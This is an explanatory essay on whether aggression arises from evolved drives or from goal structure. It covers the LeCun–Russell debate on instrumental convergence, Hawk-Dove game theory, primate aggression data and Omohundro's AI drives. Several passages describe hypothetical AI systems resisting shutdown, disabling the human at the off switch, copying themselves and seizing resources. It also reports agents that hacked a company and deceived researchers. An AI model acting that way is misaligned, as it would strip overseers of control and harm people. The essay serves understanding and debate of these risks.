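# Whether aggression in agents comes from evolutionary history or from goal structure

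## The dispute and its terms

Aggression is behaviour that harms another agent or removes it from a contest, whether or not emotion accompanies it. An agent, such as a person, a stag or a chess program, is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. Biologists trace aggression in animals to natural selection, which favoured individuals that fought for food, territory and mates when doing so helped them reproduce. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have no such ancestry, and researchers disagree about what that implies. Some conclude that a machine will have no urge to fight or rule unless someone builds one in. Others think a machine could be aggressive without such an urge, because any agent with a goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources, and so may harm whoever stands in its way.

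### The exchange of 2019

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, set out the evolutionary view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance. The two went together among primates because clever apes used their intelligence to gain social rank. In their view, though, intelligence is an adaptation like horns or sharp claws, which an animal uses to pursue whatever goals it has, and it does not itself create a wish to dominate.

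An evolved drive is a motive, such as anger or the craving for rank, that selection built in and that acts without any calculation of its benefit. At its strongest, the evolutionary position holds that the ability to plan does not give an agent motives. The creatures known to fear death or crave rank got those motives from selection, and intelligent species differ considerably in how much they care about rank. LeCun often cites orangutans as an intelligent species that cares little about it. AI systems did not go through natural selection, and people choose their objectives, so on this view a machine would want power only if someone had made it want power.

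LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed in the comments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked readers to picture a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. The robot feels no hatred and has, in Russell's words, "no built-in survival instinct".

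Coffee is this robot's final goal, what it pursues for its own sake. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, pursued because it helps achieve another goal. Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro had already developed the general thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. The position's strength is that it assumes little about psychology, and the same reasoning applies if the robot's goal is to forecast the weather. Even if a designer leaves out every drive, the robot still has a reason to resist shutdown, because that reason comes from the task itself.

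Zador objected that attacking people invites retaliation, and LeCun argued that competent designers would write safeguards into the objective. Neither claimed that the coffee robot would need a survival instinct to do harm. The argument had shifted from where drives come from to whether people can specify objectives well enough. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and acted as an informal referee, summarized it the same way. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of solving that problem, while Russell would not.

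LeCun and Russell remained far apart even when they discussed the same example. LeCun mentioned in the thread that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, as evidence that people correct bad objectives when side effects appear. Russell took the same history as evidence that capable engineers had put the wrong objective into a system connected to billions of people. Both were right about Facebook, but the coffee argument is about agents that have some means of stopping people from changing their objective, which Facebook's software did not have.

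### A gap in the inference

The line under the article's headline summarized the evolutionary case: AI never needed to evolve, so it did not develop the survival instinct that leads to the impulse to dominate. Alexander Turner, who was then trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence, later pointed out the flaw on his site, turntrout. Evolution produces a survival instinct, but that does not show that nothing else can. Similarly, a street can be wet without rain if a pipe has burst. (Turner calls the error affirming the consequent, but the form he writes out is usually called denying the antecedent.) The inference works only if selection is the only possible source of self-protective behaviour, and the coffee robot is a counterexample to that.

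Turner did think the article raised a good question: if people choose the objective, why must it be one that rewards seeking power? Russell stipulated the reward, the human and the button, so his example shows that a goal can be enough to produce an attack, but not how often it would be, or whether the systems people actually train resemble his robot. Turner thought everyone in the thread had missed the question worth arguing about: given an environment and some beliefs about which objectives an agent might have, how likely is it that seeking power is the best course, or that training produces an agent that seeks it?

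### The argument in 2026

LeCun repeated his position at a conference in February 2026, saying that machines will desire domination only "if we hardwire it into them", according to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). He said that people crave prestige because they are social animals, and that their intelligence has nothing to do with it.

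The philosopher Maarten Boudry made a fuller case in March 2026, in an essay that also appears as Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*. Boudry presents the coffee argument fairly, then disputes its use of the word "goal". An animal's goals hold across every situation it meets. They trace back to genes that last only by reaching the next generation, which usually requires the animal to stay alive. A chess program's goal covers one game, or even one move, and no chess engine resists being switched off just before checkmate. Boudry thinks AI systems can have similarly limited goals, which apply only while the system is running and always give way to new instructions. Such an agent has no reason to guard its own future. Boudry makes an exception for machines that evolve. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls Darwinian selection a proven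 source of selfish and aggressive creatures, whether biological or digital.

This is a better objection than the one in the 2019 headline, because it challenges the coffee argument's premise that the agent cares about an outcome after it is shut down. But a good part of it is advice. Boudry writes that the goals people encode "should always be conditional and time-bounded", which doesn't show that training will produce the goals designers intended. The chess engine is also an easy case, because none of its moves affects whether it is unplugged. An agent that can read email and run commands on a server may well find an action that does.

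Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio and later won a Nobel Prize, takes the opposite side. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026), he was asked whether Anthropic's AI model Claude has a survival instinct. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it, and so will derive the goal of surviving even if nobody supplies it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied in the same piece that people do not work like this, and that someone sent for coffee does not start hoarding the world's resources to make sure nothing can stop them.

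Mitchell's point counts against Hinton's "any". It counts less against the coffee robot example, because a person on an errand has many other final goals, such as staying on decent terms with the neighbours, and those may account for the restraint. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo went further and held that self-preservation cannot be a subgoal at all. He told Quanta Magazine that only something with a precarious body that it must constantly maintain would care about existing. He may be right about that, but a robot that disables the person at the switch does harm whether or not it cares about existing.

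*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example Hinton has since added, of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would see that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better, and probably didn't mean for it to get rid of them. But understanding the request doesn't guarantee that the system will want the same thing. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes Hinton that November as saying that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things". Zador and LeCun started from the same premise in 2019, that intelligence brings no goals with it, and were reassured that a clever machine need not want power. Hinton is alarmed because such a machine also need not want what is good for people.

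In 2019 LeCun could also say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, but that has changed. In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Hinton, as Ma reports, the agents had instructions to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and went on to cooperate and to deceive the researchers about what they had done. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. His description fits the break-in better than the deception. It is also close to what Russell would have predicted, because it involves a task and an obstacle but no drive.

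### History and mechanism

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing how a trait works with why organisms have it, two questions that biologists routinely separate. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, describes how Ernst Mayr drew this distinction and how the ethologist Niko Tinbergen expanded it in 1963 to cover a behaviour's mechanism, its development in the individual, its evolutionary history and its survival value. A stag charges because of its hormones and the sight of a rival, and also because stags that charged left more offspring. Both explanations are true, and they do not compete. According to *Through Time and Across Traits*, many apparent disagreements disappear once the disputants see that they are answering different questions about the same trait.

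Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, applied Tinbergen's scheme to machines, which also have mechanisms and a course of development. Under this scheme, Zador and LeCun give a mostly historical account, since they explain how animals came to have certain motives. Russell describes a mechanism, reasoning from ends to means, and does not explain how the agent acquired its end. A burglar's greed may have evolved in the Pleistocene even if he needed only recent reasoning to plan to drug the guard dog.

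Part of the dispute remains, though. It is still unclear whether a history other than evolution, such as training, can produce either mechanism. The two mechanisms should also behave differently. An evolved drive can start a fight that gains the animal nothing, whereas an agent that reasons well drops an instrumental goal once that goal stops helping.

### Kinds of aggression, and dominance

Psychologists usually include intention in the definition of aggression. *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment*, for example, defines it as behaviour directed at another "with the intention to cause harm that the other wants to avoid". Nobody can tell with much confidence what an ant or a language model intends, so the broader definition at the start of this section leaves intention out. That definition also covers some accidental harm, so one has to ask in each case what the harm did for the agent.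 Self-preservation alone, such as a program copying itself to another server to escape deletion, does not count as aggression because it does not attack anyone.

Reactive aggression is an impulsive attack set off by threat or provocation, such as a child hitting back after being teased. Proactive aggression is a deliberate attack made to gain something, such as a child using force to dominate other children. Both examples come from *The Short-Term Influence of Sibling Proactive and Reactive Aggression*. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that researchers dispute a strict division between the two types because one person can do both. The distinction is still useful here because the coffee argument explains why an agent would have a reason for proactive aggression but does not explain rage.

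Dominance is a stable pattern in which one agent of a pair presses its claim and the other yields. A hierarchy is a network of such pairs. *Assertive, trainable and older dogs are perceived as more dominant* explains that ethologists treat dominance as a fact about the pair, while psychologists have often treated it as a personality trait. The difference matters because an agent can be dominant without wanting to be. Hinton says in Ma's report that a much smarter AI would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". He is predicting dominance and denying that it requires a drive to dominate.

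### How AI systems acquire their behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, making behaviour that earned reward more likely. It adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Theorists model the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, chances of moving between states, and rewards. Russell's robot faces a very small problem of this kind, and its optimal policy, the one that earns the most reward on average, includes pressing the button. In practice, training may stop well short of the optimal policy.

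A reward also does not automatically become the agent's goal. Turner specifically warns against assuming that it does, because reward strengthens some of the computations inside a system but does not settle what, if anything, the system ends up pursuing. A robot rewarded for fetching coffee might come to value coffee, or it might only acquire a habit of going to the kitchen.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, are trained in two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. The later stages, called post-training, shape how the pretrained model behaves. One common post-training method trains the model on people's ratings of its answers. Field reports that Hinton objects to this method because producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended.

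Training could make AI systems aggressive through two routes besides evolved drives and reasoning about goals. Selection during training could favour aggressive behaviour wherever it earns reward or helps one system outlast its competitors, much as natural selection did among animals. A model could also learn patterns of threats, revenge and rivalry by imitating human text, even though it has no ancestors and nothing to gain from aggression.

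## How natural selection produces fighting and rank

Male animals generally don't fight to the death or grow the deadliest weapons they could, though one might expect both if natural selection favours males that win fights. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) gives several examples. In many snake species, the males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously but don't attack when a rival turns away and exposes its side. The Arabian oryx's horns point so far backwards that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight.

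Biologists at the time mostly explained this restraint by its benefit to the species, which would lose too many members if every quarrel ended in injury. But selection also works within a species. If a snake that bit its rivals left more offspring than one that wrestled, biting would spread, even if it harmed the species. Maynard Smith and Price thought selection between groups could overcome this only in rather special circumstances, so they looked for a way restraint could benefit the individual animal.

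### The Hawk-Dove game

The simplest evolutionary explanation of fighting uses the Hawk-Dove game, also called Chicken, in which each side in a contest either escalates or gives way. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) describes two animals of one species competing for a prize that raises the winner's fitness, the number of offspring it can expect to leave, by V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its fitness by C. A dove only displays, and leaves if the other animal attacks.

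When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning a prize worth V or suffering an injury that subtracts C, so its average gain is (V − C)/2. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the whole prize and the dove leaves unhurt with nothing. When two doves meet, each wins the prize half the time.

| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

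Let p be the share of hawks in the population, V the value of the prize, and C the harm from an injury. A hawk's average payoff is p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and a dove's is (1 − p)V/2, so hawks do better by (V − pC)/2. This advantage is positive while hawks are rare, so they multiply, but it shrinks as they meet each other more often. If C is greater than V, the advantage reaches zero at p = V/C and doves do better above that share, so the population settles there. If V is greater than C, the advantage never reaches zero and the whole population becomes hawks.

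If a prize is worth 4 and an injury subtracts 10, a fight between two hawks averages −3 for each. When 40% of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. At 20% hawks, hawks would average 2.6 and doves 1.6, so hawks would become more common. At 60%, hawks would average −0.2 and doves 0.8, so hawks would become less common.

These animals would all do better if there were no hawks, because doves that meet only doves earn 2 each. But a lone hawk among them would earn 4, so a population of only doves can't last. Restraint in this model does not evolve for the good of the species, and there is less of it than would be best for the species.

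Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, no rare mutant can do better. In the stable mix here, either 40% of the animals are hawks for life or every animal escalates in 40% of its contests. Either way, 16% of meetings turn into real fights (0.4 × 0.4). According to course notes from the University of Helsinki (2011), escalated fights are much rarer than this in nature. They would also be rarer in the model if its animals reacted to what an opponent does, or if some were bigger, hungrier or better placed than others.

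### What Maynard Smith and Price simulated

In Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 simulation, animals could react to their opponents' moves. Two animals took turns, and on each turn an animal could use conventional tactics such as wrestling, use dangerous ones such as biting, or retreat. A dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then always retreated. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury and lost 2 for a scratch. Animals that avoided serious injury also gained up to 20 points for the time and energy they saved in a short contest.

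Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies, all with the same fighting ability:

- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and flees from anyone who does.
- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics.
- Bully attacks, but backs down from an opponent that keeps fighting back.
- Retaliator fights conventionally unless attacked, and then hits back.
- Prober-Retaliator behaves like Retaliator, except that about one time in twenty it tries an unprovoked attack, and it keeps attacking if the opponent doesn't hit back.

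They ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. Each row of the table gives the average points that the five strategies earned against one kind of opponent.

| Opponent | Mouse | Hawk | Bully | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Against Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Against Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
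| Against Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Against Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

Each row also shows the average payoff to a newcomer of each type in a population made up almost entirely of that row's opponent. Among Hawks, a Hawk averages −19.5 while a Mouse gets 19.5 by leaving at once, so Hawks lose ground. Among Mice, a Hawk averages 80.0, and Mice soon lose ground. Among Retaliators, no type does better than the residents' 29.0, and a Hawk does very badly because its opponents hit back. Limited fighting won because it served the individual's own interests. Retaliation makes reckless attack dangerous to the attacker, and an animal that retreats unhurt can try for another mate later.

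Retaliator's win falls slightly short of the strict definition of stability, because Mice never attack first either and so also score 29.0 among Retaliators. Mice can therefore spread by chance, and once they make up more than about 7% of the population, occasional unprovoked attacks become advantageous and Prober-Retaliators take over. Maynard Smith and Price noted that any real population contains some animals that act like Mice because they are young, old or ill. So the likely result is a population whose members fight with restraint and sometimes test whether an opponent will fight back.

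The result also depends on the numbers chosen. If the chance of injury per dangerous move rises from 10% to 90%, Hawk becomes stable, because whoever strikes first nearly always wins. All-out fighting is also the best policy if the penalty for retreat is as large as the penalty for injury, as it would be for a male that fights one battle in its life and fathers offspring only if it wins. If the penalty for injury rises to 500, as for a long-lived animal with many chances to mate, caution does even better.

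The same payoffs can produce more than one stable outcome. Maynard Smith and Parker report a correction by Gale and Eaves (1975), who found that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is also stable. With the payoffs in the table, that mixture is about 58% Hawks. Whether a species ends up with restrained retaliators or this much more aggressive mixture depends on how its ancestors behaved when the process began. Besides leaving drives behind, evolutionary history can therefore determine which of two stable patterns a population reaches.

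In some contests neither animal can injure the other, and the one that displays longer wins. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, showed that no fixed display time is stable in such contests. If all the animals displayed for ten minutes, a mutant that displayed for eleven would win every time, and if displaying that long reduced fitness by more than the prize added, a mutant that left immediately would do better. The stable solution is to display for an unpredictable time, with short displays more common than long ones. On average, displaying then reduces the two contestants' combined fitness by as much as the prize adds. Displays by Siamese fighting fish fit the model fairly well. They vary a lot in length, and observers found no consistent difference between the eventual winner and loser until close to the end.

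### How fights turn into rank

Most real opponents are unequally matched, and an animal that can judge its chances can avoid many fights. Suppose an opponent is certain to fight, and an animal has a chance q of beating it. If the prize is worth V and losing causes an injury with harm C, fighting is worth qV − (1 − q)C on average and leaving is worth 0. Fighting is better than leaving only if q is above C/(V + C), which is about 71% when V is 4 and C is 10. With those values, an evenly matched or weaker animal should leave without a fight.

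Funnel-web spiders, which compete for webs, do roughly this. *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (Maynard Smith, 1989) reports that they first vibrate the web, which reveals any difference in mass, and the smaller spider then retreats. Experimenters could turn a likely loser into a winner by gluing a small lead weight to its back. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that escalated fights should still happen when contestants have poor information about which has the advantage.

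A difference between two animals can settle a contest even if it has nothing to do with strength. Suppose that owners of a territory fight and intruders leave. With the same prize and injury cost, each animal averages 2, because it is the owner half the time. A mutant that always fought would earn 4 as owner and −3 as intruder, an average of 0.5. One that never fought would average 1. Neither mutant can spread, so ownership settles the contest much as a coin toss would. The opposite custom, in which owners leave and intruders fight, is also stable in the model, but Maynard Smith and Parker argued that such customs are unlikely in nature when one side has more to gain or fights better.

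The animals in the 1973 simulation had no memory of earlier contests. If they had remembered them, the same calculation would have produced rank. An animal that thought its chances were even and then lost has evidence that they are worse than even, and so well short of 71%. It should therefore give way when it meets the same opponent again. The winner then gets the prize without a fight and becomes the dominant one of the pair. Each animal only has to recognise the other and remember what happened, without any idea of rank.

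This explains why losers yield, but not why an animal would want to climb in rank. Maynard Smith treated a place in the pecking order as a prize like any other, worth the extra offspring that a higher place brings. If high rank reliably brings more matings, selection can favour animals that care about rank directly, even when no particular meal or mate is at stake.

How much an animal should risk for a resource depends on the alternatives. A bird that wins a territory gains the difference between breeding there and breeding in the next best place. An animal that wins a food item saves the effort of finding another like it, so a fig in a forest full of figs is hardly worth even a minor injury. A rich patch in a poor landscape may well be worth fighting over if it is compact enough for one animal or group to guard and what it yields justifies the effort and risk of guarding it.

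### Why selection builds drives

A stag doesn't calculate V/C, the ratio of the value of winning to the harm from injury, before it fights. Maynard Smith wrote that classical game theory assumes rational players, whereas in the biological version "natural selection replaces reason". An animal can't observe how a fight will affect its number of descendants, but it can notice that a rival is large or has bitten it, or that it won last time. Selection favours animals that respond to such cues in ways that, on average, led their ancestors to leave more offspring. Fear makes an animal leave when injury is likely, anger makes it hit back, and the pleasure of winning gives it a reason to compete again.

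*The aggressive brain* (2025) reports that the brain areas controlling these responses, including parts of the hypothalamus and amygdala, don't appear to specialise in aggression, and that some researchers regard aggression as a product of a larger network that regulates social behaviour generally. The prefrontal cortex seems to restrain that network, and rats with damage to its lower part become more aggressive. Hormones also change aggression with the season. In male marine iguanas on the Galápagos, testosterone and hostility to other males both rise in the mating season, and the males live together peacefully when testosterone falls.

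A rough rule is also easier to build than a calculation. Maynard Smith and Price thought genes could more easily make a snake that never uses its fangs in certain situations than one that uses them only up to an exact intensity. Boxers likewise distinguish between fair and foul blows, which is much simpler than limiting the damage each blow does.

A drive responds to its cue even when the usual benefit is absent. A motorist who chases a stranger for cutting in front of him risks a crash or a beating, and since the two will probably never meet again, he can't gain a reputation for standing up for himself. Retaliation was presumably more useful among people who met every day. Selection can weaken a drive that is no longer useful, but only over generations, and only if people with a stronger drive leave fewer children than people with a weaker one.

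Retaliation can be a bad move even in the setting that favours it. Against a Hawk, Retaliator did worst of the five strategies in the 1973 simulation, averaging −22.3, while Mouse did best by running away. Retaliation persisted because Hawks were rare and it kept them rare. Anger keeps a Retaliator fighting a Hawk when calculating the payoff would make it leave.

Rage may also work as a threat. The best reply to a Hawk is to leave at once, so an animal gains by looking like one. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that this is why some threat displays look like maniacal fury. But if all animals fake it, selection favours those that call the bluff. A kind of madness that is hard to fake avoids this problem. For example, male elephants periodically enter a state called musth, in which a dark fluid runs down the face and other elephants keep away. Maynard Smith and Price thought that musth might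 raise a male's rank for some time after it ended, presumably because the others remember it.

### Humans, chimpanzees and bonobos

Richard Wrangham, a primatologist at Harvard, argues that reactive and proactive aggression can change separately, so selection can increase one without increasing the other. He told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that both kinds involve the same parts of the brain but different wiring between them, and that breeders can produce rats with more proactive and less reactive aggression. In The Ecologist's *The evolution of human aggression*, he adds that in cats, connections between the two pathways let one kind inhibit the other.

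Wrangham (2018), in *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, compares proactive and reactive aggression in humans, chimpanzees and bonobos. Humans and chimpanzees have a strong tendency to proactive aggression, but bonobos do not. Humans have a low tendency to reactive aggression compared with chimpanzees, and are more like bonobos in this respect. He thinks this settles an old quarrel about human nature, because followers of Hobbes were right that people are capable of planned violence and followers of Rousseau were right that people seldom lash out.

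Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, estimates that aggressive conflict within groups is two to three orders of magnitude less frequent in humans than in wild chimpanzees and bonobos. Death rates from fighting between groups, however, are of the same order of magnitude in chimpanzees and mobile hunter-gatherers.

Wrangham argues that language allowed weaker men to plan together and kill domineering ones, which over some 300,000 years selected against impulsive fighting, a little as breeders selected for tameness in foxes. The idea fits the fact that human leaders rely on allies to gain power, while a chimpanzee alpha male beats the others one at a time. But *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Wrangham as writing that nobody can work out how often such executions happened in the distant past. *Targeted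 conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* also points out that chimpanzees kill adults of their own group. The ability to gang up on a bully therefore can't fully explain the decline in impulsive fighting, though the planning that language allows might.

The bonobo part of the comparison is now less certain. For *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (2024), Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues followed individual males in three bonobo communities at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo and two chimpanzee communities at Gombe in Tanzania. Observers recorded every act of aggression a followed male gave or received, including chases, charges and physical attacks.

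| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Males followed | 12 | 14 |
| Hours of observation | 2,047 | 7,309 |
| Aggressive interactions | 521 | 654 |
| Median acts per hour | 0.24 | 0.085 |
| Median acts per hour with physical contact | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| Acts by the followed males against females | 16 | 211 |
| Acts by females against the followed males | 82 | 12 |
| Share of the males' own attacks made with male allies | 1.0% | 13.2% |

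Aggression was 2.8 times as frequent among the bonobos, and aggression involving physical contact was 3.0 times as frequent. Most of the aggression was between males, and it seems to have helped them reproduce. In both species, males that made more physical attacks mated more often with females showing signs of fertility, and two of the most aggressive bonobos had fathered 80% of the offspring sired by the males in the study.

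Mouginot and colleagues offer a Hawk-Dove explanation. A male chimpanzee that starts a fight may also have to face his opponent's allies, and chimpanzees sometimes kill each other, whereas no one has confirmed a killing by bonobos. Male chimpanzees also need one another to defend their territory, so a fight within the group can hurt them later. Because fighting is more dangerous for them than for bonobos, they start fewer fights. In the worked example above, doubling the harm from injury from 10 to 20 would cut the hawks from 40% to 20% and the share of meetings that end in a fight from 16% to 4%. On this account, bonobos squabble more than chimpanzees because it is safer for them, despite their reputation for gentleness.

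The finding doesn't refute Wrangham's comparison outright, because Mouginot and colleagues didn't sort the attacks into reactive and proactive. But they suggest that most fighting inside groups may be reactive, and if so, bonobo males are a poor example of an even temper. The difference in severity between chimpanzee and bonobo aggression is the best-supported part of the comparison. Museum skeletons also show more injuries in chimpanzees.

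Two communities of one species and three of the other are also a small sample for a claim about whole species. Another field study, of chimpanzees at Kalinzu in Uganda and bonobos at Wamba, found more physical aggression among the chimpanzee males. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared 9 groups of chimpanzees with 13 groups of bonobos, 189 animals in all, in zoos, where the two species live in more similar conditions. It found no overall difference in how often the species were aggressive, with or without physical contact, though the statistical support for "no difference" was weak to moderate. Groups of the same species differed a great deal from one another.

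The species did differ in who attacked whom. Relative to other aggression in their groups, male chimpanzees directed more at females, and female bonobos directed more at males. Since this pattern appears both in the wild and in zoos, it is more likely to be a product of natural selection in each species than the overall rate of aggression, which looks more like a response to local conditions.

Food supply and female receptivity can both change what animals gain by fighting. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* describes the theory that a larger and steadier food supply lets female bonobos stay together all year, choose less aggressive mates and form coalitions against violent males. *Comparisons of between-group differentiation in male kinship between bonobos and chimpanzees* suggests that bonobo groups, which often merge and forage together when they meet,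 may have less need to defend a territory. Female bonobos are also sexually receptive for longer than female chimpanzees, so males have less reason to take females from neighbouring groups.

### Orangutans, elephants and testosterone

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun used orangutans to argue against the coffee robot example. He wrote that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives, and asked how else one could explain the absence of domination in non-social animals such as orangutans. Orangutans are intelligent and have goals, such as eating and staying alive. If power is useful for nearly any goal, they should want it, but they don't seem to.

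Duke Health's *Apes, not Monkeys, Ace IQ Tests* reports that orangutans and chimpanzees consistently beat monkeys and lemurs on a range of intelligence tests. Both species rank near the top but live very different social lives, so intelligence can't by itself produce a desire for rank.

The conclusion about instrumental goals doesn't follow, because it assumes that rank would be useful to an orangutan. LeCun's word "non-social" suggests that it mostly wouldn't be. An animal that forages alone spends little time competing with any particular neighbour. It has no group to lead and no allies to reward, and driving another ape out of a fruit tree only saves it the trouble of finding the next one. Even an orangutan that reasoned perfectly about its own interests would usually not bother with dominance. Either weak instrumental goals or the small benefit of dominance could explain why orangutans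 are peaceful, so the example doesn't show which explanation is right.

The Scientific American article contains a better test. Zador and LeCun mention that competing male orangutans occasionally fight for access to females. Two males can't share that access, and neither can easily find a substitute. So an ape that supposedly doesn't seek dominance fights when it has enough to gain, as a payoff explanation predicts. This doesn't show that the orangutan calculates anything, because selection could have given males a drive that acts only around rivals and fertile females. To show that instrumental goals are weak, LeCun would need an animal that can plan and would clearly gain from rank but still doesn't pursue it.

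The article also claims that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and elephants are its best evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. The two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't account for the difference. The iguanas also support the claim. It therefore has some merit within a species, at least for males.

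Bonobos fit this account less easily, because females commonly outrank males and attack them far more often than female chimpanzees attack male chimpanzees. Female coalitions explain the bonobo hierarchy better than testosterone does. If testosterone explained rank, we would expect female bonobos to have unusually high levels relative to males, but *Plasma Testosterone and Androstenedione Levels Follow the Same Sex-Specific Patterns* found the same pattern of sex differences in bonobos and chimpanzees.

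The comparison is also between a mechanism and an ability, and it leaves out what the animal gains from aggression. In Zador and LeCun's own account, male elephants fight because winning brings matings. Testosterone is part of how a male's body responds to that reward. A machine's lack of testosterone is a good reason to expect no mating-season aggression, but a much weaker reason to expect no conflict, because another mechanism could respond to another reward.

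### Payoffs other than fitness

Fitness enters the Hawk-Dove calculation only as the unit for measuring V and C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that V stands for an increase in fitness in biology and needs another interpretation when the model describes culture. Biologists borrowed the mathematics from the study of human conflict, where players choose strategies by reasoning about what they want. Maynard Smith saw a great advantage in applying it to animals, because food and injury can both be measured by their effect on reproduction, while it is hard to put money and death on a single scale for people.

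The hawk-dove equilibrium requires something that makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common. In animals this is differential reproduction, but learning from results or deliberate choice can have the same effect. The model doesn't specify how large the prizes and injuries are for any particular machine, and if the prize is small enough, it predicts hardly any fighting. But if a win adds four points and losing a fight subtracts ten, it predicts 40% hawks whether the points are offspring, money or the reward used to train a program.

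## How pursuing a goal gives reasons to survive and gather resources

The Hawk-Dove calculation applies to a machine only if the machine has something to win, and it isn't obvious what a chess program would fight over. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, each worked out a detailed answer, known as the thesis of instrumental convergence.

### Omohundro's chess robot

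In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, applies the argument to a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He says that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

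Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. Some of those actions change the system itself. A chess robot that speeds up its own search plays better from then on, so it has a strong reason to improve its software. But a change that subtly altered its goal would spoil everything it did afterwards, so the robot also has reason to study how it works and to make its goal explicit.

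He then argues that such a system will make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up anywhere better by his own standards. Other people can exploit this to take his money. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that avoids all such losses acts as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of the scores it gives to possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Rivals in markets and in nature exploit only the inconsistencies they have found, but a machine that inspects its own design could remove the others before they are exploited.

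An agent with a clear goal has reason to keep it. If an agent that loves books lets someone give it the goal of burning them, it will end up working against what it now values. An agent also has reason to stay in operation. A chess-playing robot, for example, can't play if it is turned off. More computing power would help it play better, and so would money for chess books and tutors, an example from *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). The goal of playing chess doesn't include avoiding harm to others while getting these resources.

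The step about consistency is the weakest, because an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its circular preferences may lose little by having them. But the argument about survival doesn't depend on that step, since the robot only has to compare a future in which it is running with one in which it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) applies this reasoning to companies, insect hives and bacteria as well, and rejects the objection that it works only for systems that evolved.

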